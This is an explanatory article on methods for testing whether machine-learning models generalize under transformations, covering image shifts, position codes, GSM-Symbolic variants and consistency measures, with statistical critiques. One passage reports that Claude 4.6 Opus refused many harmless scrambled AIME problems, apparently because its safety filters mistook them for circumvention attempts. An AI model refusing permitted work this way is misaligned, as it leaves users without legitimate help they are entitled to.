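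All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the original test set. The researchers also tested them on sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that assumes a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words would score 0%.

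Copies of BERT differed so much that someone who trained only one could have reached almost any conclusion about the model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later research found that the copies that did well and those that did badly occupy separate regions of low training error, with higher error in between. This suggests that the copies had learned different kinds of solution.

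Some of the difference in scores between seeds arises because some copies happen to suit a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that for the smaller version of BERT on another task, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the underlying differences between copies had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. This effect is far too small to explain a spread of 66 points.

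The control is to train several copies with different seeds and report the whole range of results. Five copies may be too few. In Gray's experiment, only 10% of the short training runs recovered the hidden result. At that rate, five runs would all fail 59% of the time, and it would take 22 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

### Skipped pixels

Other causes lie in how a network handles the transformed input. One is *downsampling*, in which a network keeps only some of its filter responses, such as every second one. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested widely used networks on 1,000 photographs. Under some conditions, moving a photograph by one pixel changed the network's top answer almost 30% of the time, although people could not see the difference.

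Global pooling does not prevent this, because it cannot recover responses that the network has already discarded. The table adapts an example from Azulay and Weiss in which a bright dot moves by one cell on a strip of seven cells.

| Step | Dot in cell 4 | Dot in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original strip | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Keep every second cell | 0 0 0 0 (total 0) | 0 1 0 0 (total 1) |
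| Blur the original strip instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Then keep every second cell | 0 4 4 0 (total 8) | 1 6 1 0 (total 8) |
| Then set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 (total 0) | 0 6 0 0 (total 6) |

Without blurring, the dot disappears from one strip and survives in the other. Blurring first makes the totals equal because it removes detail too fine for the samples to capture. By the *sampling theorem*, a signal needs at least two samples for every cycle of its finest detail. But networks also set weak responses to zero after most layers, which can make the totals differ again. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with added blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time for small pictures on a black background.

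To check whether downsampling causes the failures, the tester can shift the image by exact multiples of the network's total downsampling factor. If the failures disappear at those shifts, downsampling is responsible. The factor is 60 for the network InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600 (60 horizontal positions times 60 vertical ones). Downsampling could also explain the checkerboard of good and bad positions that Biscione and Bowers found in ResNet-50.

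A second check is to train a network that does not downsample. Azulay and Weiss trained one on small pictures and found it perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as the ordinary version, at around 80%. Such a network would be too slow for large pictures. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small, realistic changes to images poorly.

### Photographers center their subjects

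The networks had trained on randomly cropped photographs, so they could have learned to ignore small shifts despite downsampling. Azulay and Weiss attribute the networks' failure to do this to the way the photographs are framed. For instance, almost all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. A network can do well on such pictures by ignoring small shifts of large, central faces, without learning anything about small dogs in corners.

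To test this, the researchers measured how typical each new image was by its average similarity to the ten most similar training images, using a network's internal features. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical images but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though they cropped all the images as in training.

This failure reflects a local pattern in what the networks learned. Downsampling made them sensitive to shifts, and training removed that sensitivity only for images similar to those in the training set.

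Azulay and Weiss also trained networks on a set of small images plus shifted and resized copies. This mainly helped the networks handle changes like those in training. To separate the effect of a shift from the effect of an unusual image, a tester should therefore compare equally typical images.

### Cropping, blurring and changed answers

Shifting a photograph leaves an empty strip that the tester has to fill. The tester can instead cut a window out of a larger photograph and move the window, but then part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters. The tester can also shrink the photograph and move it on a black background. This keeps the whole scene, but the resulting image looks unlike the training images.

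The choice of method can affect the result more than the shift itself. For one copy of ResNet-50, a one-pixel shift changed the answer 14% of the time with the first method and 29% with the second. For another copy, distributed with different software, the figures were 6% and 20%. To check whether the black background mattered, Azulay and Weiss also filled the empty area with averages of nearby pixels.

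Rotation has a further side effect. A quarter turn only rearranges the pixels of a square image, but most other angles place the new pixels between the old ones, so the program has to estimate their values. This is called *interpolation*, and it blurs the image. A half-pixel shift shows the effect on a row with one bright pixel:

0 0 1 0 0 → 0 0 ½ ½ 0

Shifting it back gives 0 ¼ ½ ¼ 0, which is in the right place but blurred.

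As a control, the tester can run the model on images rotated by, say, 30 degrees and then back again. These images are upright, but they have been interpolated twice and have lost any corners that left the frame. If the model still does well, neither blurring nor lost corners can explain its failure on images rotated once. If it does badly, the cause may be the extra damage from the second interpolation, so the tester can repeat the experiment with quarter turns, which need no interpolation.

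A transformation can also change the right answer, as when an upside-down 6 becomes a 9. The best control is to give people the transformed examples. If they choose the expected answer less often than they did on the originals, the problem is in the answers or the images. Blüml and colleagues had 128 people play altered games, which served as this control.

Testing people on every example is expensive, but it can help to look first at the examples that several trained copies of a model all get wrong. All 100 models trained by McCoy and colleagues got the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test examples wrong. Some of these were just hard, but the researchers found that others arguably had the wrong label.

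### Position from the edge of the image

Built-in invariance can be weaker than the design suggests. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) trained a convolutional network to tell whether an identical patch was in the top left or bottom right of an image. The network got every answer right, even though it had only a single layer of filters followed by global pooling, which in theory made the task impossible.

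It did so by using the edges of the image. Suppose a filter is five pixels wide and must fit inside the image. As it slides along a row, it multiplies the leftmost pixel only by its left-hand weight, but multiplies a pixel in the middle by each of its five weights in turn. If the left-hand weight is zero, the filter never responds to something at the left edge but does respond to the same thing in the middle. The usual remedy is to surround the image with a thin border of zeros, so that the filter multiplies the leftmost pixel by three of the five weights. With a wider border, it multiplies every pixel by all five.

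In a second experiment, networks classified whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and the others were near the bottom. Kayhan and van Gemert then tested the networks on images with the same arrangement and on images with top and bottom swapped.

| Treatment of the border | Positions as in training | Positions swapped |
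|---|---|---|
| No added border | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual border of zeros | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wider border of zeros | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Opposite edges joined | 73.7% | 73.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0.2% means the network relied on height and ignored the order of the colors. The wider border removed the height cue, which also lowered the score on the original arrangement because part of that score had come from the cue.

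Moving objects away from the edge is not a reliable control. ResNet-18, a deeper network, could learn to tell the two positions apart even with an extra margin of 128 pixels, although no pixel in a standard image is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge. Changing the border and retraining is a better check. This check may matter most for small training sets. With 50 images per class, a wider border raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but it made little difference with plenty of data.

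Kayhan and van Gemert add that position is sometimes useful evidence, since the sky is usually at the top of a photograph.

### Shifted position codes and the ceiling

Text can be shifted too. Many language models add a learned vector for each position to the vector for the word found there. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, changed only the positions. If *W* gives the vector for a word and *P* the vector for a position, the model's input for word number *i* changes from

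*W*(word) + *P*(*i*)

to

*W*(word) + *P*(*i* + *k*)

With *k* = 100, a sentence starts at position 101 instead of 1, but its words and their order stay the same.

Researchers tested four families of models on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Accuracy fell sharply when the sentences were shifted, except in RoBERTa. GPT-2 gave more than 70% of sentences their highest probability when they were not shifted. On other tasks, larger models in Meta's OPT family were no more robust than smaller ones.

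Part of the first drop in performance came from the test's format. The models normally see a special marker at the start of their input, and shifting this marker along with the text made the results worse. Leaving it in place and adding a second marker before the sentence improved them considerably, and the reported results use this arrangement.

Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned models at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300 and tested each model at all four. Accuracy fell when the test shift differed from the training shift, as expected if the models had learned a local pattern. But models trained and tested at the same nonzero shift also did worse than models trained and tested at zero.

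This design provides a *ceiling*, the score of a separate model trained on transformed data. Let *A* be the frozen model's accuracy on the original test set, *B* its accuracy on the transformed set, and *C* the ceiling. Then

*A* − *B* = (*A* − *C*) + (*C* − *B*)

If *A* is 90%, *B* is 60% and *C* is 80%, the frozen model's accuracy dropped 30 points. A model trained on transformed data would also have lost about ten of those points, and the other 20 depend on the training data.

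The transformation can't have made the task harder, as a low ceiling usually suggests, because the text was identical. The models had probably had less practice during their earlier training with text that starts at the later positions. *SHAPE* (2021) proposes to prevent this problem by shifting the positions at random during training. The ceiling can also be too high if the separate model learns to exploit a trace that the transformation leaves behind.

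### What a lookup would score

A *nearest-neighbor baseline* helps show whether a model has gone beyond its training examples. It answers each test question by copying the answer of the most similar training example. If the trained model scores no better than this baseline on the transformed set, there is no reason to think it learned a rule. If it scores much better, that kind of similarity can't explain its success, though another kind might.

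Trained models can fail to beat this control. In *CellARC* (2025), a benchmark built from cellular automata, the control is an untrained baseline that looks up small local patterns in the examples. Among the large trained networks, only one type of transformer consistently beat it on both of the benchmark's test sets.

### Inoculation

These controls may still leave open whether the model could handle the transformed data if it had seen a little of it, which testing a frozen model can't show. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a test for this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (this is a different Liu from the one who studied late generalization). They train the model briefly on a small number of the difficult examples, then test it again on new examples of both the difficult and the original kind.

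If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably has a deeper weakness. If its score on the original test falls, the two sets may conflict. This result is harder to interpret.

Liu and colleagues used this method on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set of difficult examples added the irrelevant words "and true is true" to the second sentence. After training on 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, one model recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost and still did well on the original test. Extra training hardly helped with examples that had spelling mistakes, even when the model received individual letters as input.

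On examples involving numbers, the same model recovered completely after training on 100 examples but got much worse on the original test. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic so quickly. The researchers found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on these examples. For instance, 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same answer. A quick recovery can therefore mean that the model found a new shortcut in the difficult examples.

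*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar trade-off with questions about tables. Training on a few hundred altered examples improved results on those examples but made the model worse on the original ones. The method also fails if nearly all the difficult examples have the same answer, because the model can learn to always give that answer.

How much of the network is retrained also matters. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a transformer on commands with 50 verbs, then continued on the original SCAN data with only three verbs and a single "jump". When they let all the weights change, the network did very badly on "jump". When they let only its input and output codes change, it was almost perfect. The first stage had taught the network something useful, and unrestricted retraining destroyed it. A failed inoculation may likewise result from the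 retraining rather than a limit of the model.

Inoculation shows what a model can learn from further training, but gives only indirect evidence of what it had learned before. A stricter version would retrain the model on shifted examples from some classes and test it on shifted examples from the others. If the model also improved on the other classes, it would have learned something about shifts in general, because a few memorized examples or a new shortcut for particular classes could not easily explain that improvement.

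## Testing large models whose training data are unknown

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers trained the model themselves, so they knew which transformed examples it had seen and could retrain it with a gap in the data, a new random seed or another encoding. Outsiders can rarely check what a large language model was trained on or retrain it, because most developers do not publish the data and few others could afford to repeat the training.

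When a model's training data are unknown, both passing and failing are harder to interpret. A model may pass because its training data included similar variants. It may do worse on the variants than on the originals because the originals were in its training data. Suppose a model can solve 80% of new problems of some kind and has memorized the answers to half of the original test set. It will score 90% on the originals (all of the memorized half and 80% of the rest) and 80% on the variants. The ten-point drop comes entirely from memorized answers, and the model solves the variants as well as any other new problems of that kind. Scores can also drop because the variants are harder or their format is unfamiliar.

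### New numbers in old word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, is one of the best-known tests of this kind. The researchers turned 100 test questions from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 variants in 50 sets of 100. The solution steps stay the same, but the right answer usually changes with the numbers.

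Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 22 scored lower on the variants than on the original questions. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%. GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%), and o1-mini improved slightly. The published table may contain copying errors, because it gives both versions of Gemma-7B the same 25.6% on the variants, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Changing the names in a question lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data, not reasoning logically.

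The largest drops came from adding a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted these five from the total. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell from 85.0% on the original questions to 18.0% with such details added, while o1-preview scored 77.4% with them. But some of the added details are not clearly irrelevant. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. A person might also wonder whether to count the donated items, so some of these errors may reflect a flaw in how the questions were changed.

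### Is the drop larger than chance?

The original set has only 100 questions, so its score is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini, another small Microsoft model, got 88.0% of the originals and 82.1% of the 5,000 variants right. If we treat every answer as an independent draw, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.821 × 0.179 / 5,000) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed drop, so it is 5.9 ± 6.5 points, or from −0.6 to 12.4. The interval includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 originals, and generating more variants would hardly reduce it.

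Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test, which treated the score on the original questions as exact and checked whether the scores on the 50 variant sets differed from it. For most models the difference was significant. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) used the Mirzadeh paper as a case study in weak statistics and argued that the original score is also an estimate. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not significant if the original score is treated as an estimate, but they don't think more statistical testing would add much to their argument.

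The critics' argument is stronger. If a model has learned the rule and has never seen the original questions, their numbers are just one more way to fill in the templates, so its score on them should resemble a score on a 51st variant set. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 variant sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so its score on the original questions was about 1.7 standard deviations above average, which is high but not extraordinary.

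All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so the drops in 22 of them could share a chance cause. If the original numbers happened to be easy, most models would do better on them, and the 22 drops would be much weaker evidence than 22 independent results.

### Larger numbers

The original numbers seem to have been easier. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found that the variants tend to contain larger numbers. When they also accounted for some questions being harder than others regardless of their numbers, performance changed significantly for only eight of the 20 models. Phi-3.5-mini was one of the eight, so borderline results depend on the method.

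To measure the effect of large numbers, the researchers added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each question. For example, a question containing 20 and 500 scores 1.3 + 2.7 = 4. After they allowed for this score, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

They also changed the worked examples in the prompt, and the results suggested that the drop had different causes in different models. Phi-2's drop persisted when they reworded the examples but disappeared when the model wrote code for a computer to run, so the model probably struggled with arithmetic. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the examples began by listing the known quantities, perhaps because the model had been losing track of what each number referred to. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, they found no explanation except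 patterns learned from the training data.

Długosz and colleagues don't count arithmetic errors as failures of reasoning. A supporter of the local-pattern view could reply that the rules of arithmetic also apply to large numbers, so a model that makes errors on them may have learned a rule for setting up the problem but only a local pattern for doing the arithmetic.

With a standard error of 3.3 points, a test would miss a true drop of five points about two times in three, so a non-significant result does not show that a model is unaffected. All 20 models are also small and old by current standards.

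### Looking for the remembered answer

One way to check whether a model memorized the original questions is to change a question so that its answer changes, then see whether the model still gives the old answer. This is more direct than measuring a drop in accuracy, which alone cannot show whether the model memorized them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with three older reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion weights in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They chose math questions that a model had answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and changed one number in each.

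In English, the largest model gave the old answer to 32% of the changed questions when it had to answer immediately, and to 20% when it could reason first. These figures are upper limits on memorization because the model had ten attempts at each question, and the old answer was still correct for about 10% of the changed questions.

The researchers also reworded the questions without changing the answers. The same model got 81% of these right when it answered immediately and 99% when it reasoned first. The researchers used a question if a model had answered it correctly in at least one of ten attempts, so rewording may not explain all the failures. The model might also have failed some of these questions if asked again in the original words.

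The variants can become training data too. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of GSM-Symbolic questions. The model scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants. Kutakh assumes that the variants could not have been in the training data, but Mirzadeh and colleagues had put both the templates and the variants online. The drop may be small because the model learned a rule, because it was trained on the variants, or both. *LPDS* (2026) extends the templates' lists of names and objects so that testers can generate new variants. New variants prevent a model from recalling exact answers, but it may still have been trained on the templates.

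### Analogies in a rearranged alphabet

Testers can avoid familiar material by changing the rules of the task, but the new task may require an extra skill. This problem was central to a debate about letter-string analogies. In a typical puzzle, "a b c" becomes "a b d", and the solver has to say what "h i j" becomes. The expected answer is "h i k", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, solved analogy problems about as well as people or better.

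Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rearranged the alphabet and included the new order in the prompt. If *d* and *k* trade places, for instance, the alphabet begins

a b c k e f g h i j d l

Now "a b c" becomes "a b k", and "h i j" becomes "h i d". People still did well on such puzzles, but the GPT models did considerably worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked people's general ability to draw analogies.

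Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the puzzles require working out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved such puzzles about as well as people did. A model could therefore understand the analogy and still fail because it miscounted the letters' positions.

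Lewis and Mitchell had checked for something like this by asking the models which letter came before or after another in the new alphabet, and the models usually answered correctly. That makes the missing-skill explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because small errors can add up over a puzzle's several steps.

The success with code is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, since it had to express the rule in the program, but it does not show that the model could apply the rule unaided. The two sides partly measured different things, and both used models that are now several generations old.

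### Reformatted competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. It alters the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or mixing two problems together letter by letter, but keeps the mathematics and the answers the same. The prompt removes one source of difficulty by giving the rule for recovering the original text, except when the only change is the addition of pairs of "not".

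OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the 13 changes, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, so its average is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions.

Two smaller open models did badly for other reasons. Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 *tokens* (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) and got nothing right. Unfinished answers counted as wrong, and the model may sometimes have reached the 32,000-token limit before finishing.

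The layout of the text affected even a strong model. In one version, the text runs from left to right on the first row, right to left on the second, and so on. In another, it runs down the first column and up the next. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% with the row layout and 65% with the column layout. The problems were the same, so the 34-point difference must come from handling the format. Half of the text in the row layout still reads normally, while the column layout puts letters that belong together on different lines, which breaks up the tokens.

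Golikov and colleagues describe the changes as trivial for a person with pen and paper. They checked that a program could recover every problem, which shows that no information was lost but not that recovering it is easy. Asking the models for only the recovered text would help separate decoding errors from mathematical errors.

Decoding may also make the mathematics harder because it lengthens the response. In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered problems in a row and scored only the last one. All five open models did worse on it as the number of earlier problems grew.

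The high scores are also ambiguous, because both years' problems are public. A model that has memorized an answer could decode the text, recognize the problem and give that answer. GSM-Symbolic makes recall harder by changing the numbers, but the new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Reformatting keeps the difficulty of the mathematics the same but doesn't prevent recall.

### Reading a rotated text and predicting it

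Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models can recognize the result of a transformation and whether they can work it out. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, they showed vision-language models, which accept both images and text, a picture of a short string and asked what it would read after a half turn. For instance, "86" becomes "98", because the order reverses and the 6 turns into a 9. They also asked the models to read the original and rotated pictures directly.

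They used 342 pairs of strings, each one to five characters long, and nine small models. The table gives results for three of them.

| Model | Reads the original | Reads the rotated picture | Predicts the rotated text from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.32% | 96.49% | 6.14% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.20% | 96.20% | 2.34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.42% | 99.42% | 0.29% |

The 6.14% was the best prediction score of the nine. Prompts that described the rotation in more detail did not reliably help.

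The high scores on rotated pictures are not evidence of invariance to rotation, because the models only had to read what looked like ordinary upright text. The researchers used only characters that still have a clear reading after a half turn, so a picture of "98" looks upright even if they made it by rotation.

The low prediction scores may not be due to a problem with vision, because the models still did much worse at prediction than at reading when the researchers typed the strings instead of showing pictures. To predict the result, a model has to reverse the string and replace each character, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Testing the two steps separately would show which one fails. The study did not include any of the strongest current models, so its results may not apply to them.

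The gap was smaller in a second set of 68 pairs of drawings and icons whose meaning changes when they are turned upside down. MiniCPM-V-4.5 identified 57% of the rotated pictures and predicted 26% of them from the originals.

### Three measures

These studies use different measures of success, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Average accuracy* is the share of variants a model gets right, and the *drop* is how far that falls below its accuracy on the original questions. *Consistency* is the share of original questions for which the model gets every variant right.

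Suppose a test has 100 families, each with one original and four variants.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Average accuracy on variants | Drop | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 9 points | 90% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |

Models A and B each get 40 of the 400 variants wrong. A's errors fall in ten families, while B makes one error in each of 40 families. A has the largest drop but is the most consistent, perhaps because it has memorized some originals and reliably solves most kinds of problem. B has no drop, but changing the details of a question often changes whether it succeeds. C also has no drop, but it fails half the questions.

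If a model gets a share *e* of the variants wrong and each family has *m* variants, its consistency lies between 1 − *me* (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − *e*. With an error rate of 10% and four variants per family, consistency is between 60% and 90%.

We can also estimate consistency from the spread of the GSM-Symbolic scores. Let *p* be the probability that a model gets a random variant of a given question right. Each set contains one variant of each of the 100 questions, so the variance of the set's score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by 100. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 2.99 points. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is therefore

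100 × 0.0299² ≈ 0.089

If a model answers a random variant of a question correctly with probability *p*, it gets one of two variants right and the other wrong with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which averages about 18%. For GPT-4o, whose standard deviation was 1.87 points, it is about 7%. GPT-4o's drop was only 0.1 points, but whether it got a question right still sometimes depended on the names and numbers.

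The drop in accuracy can understate how many results change, because questions that a model newly gets right cancel out those it newly gets wrong. Kutakh counted the two separately. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 variants wrong after solving the originals and 5 right after failing the originals, a net drop of 1.3 points. When it wrote a program for each problem instead, the counts were 31 and 14, a net drop of 1.7 points. The two drops are similar, but the results changed on 45 questions when the model wrote programs and on only 23 when it reasoned step by step.

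### Right every time

The newest results on the strongest models come from testing whether they answer variations of a question consistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one question and three close variations.

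The best five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, all five reached 100%. But when Kelly and colleagues required success on every repeat and every variation in a family, the five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The weaker models were much less consistent, and one model's scores on the lenient and strict measures differed by 80.1 points.

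A fall from about 97% to 86% sounds like a sign of fragility, but the stricter measure would lower almost any score. Four tries at each of four questions make 16 answers. If a model gets 3% of answers wrong and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 right in only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

or 61% of families. The actual average was much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. That pattern suggests particular weaknesses more than random slips. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text and symbols.

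Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. The questions were new, which reduces the risk that models had memorized them.

The strict measure combines two kinds of inconsistency. A model may answer the same version of a question differently on different tries, or it may always solve one version and always fail another. Only the second suggests that it learned a pattern tied to particular versions. A tester can tell them apart by comparing how often results differ between two tries at the same version with how often they differ between two versions. If the rates are equal, changing the version makes no difference.
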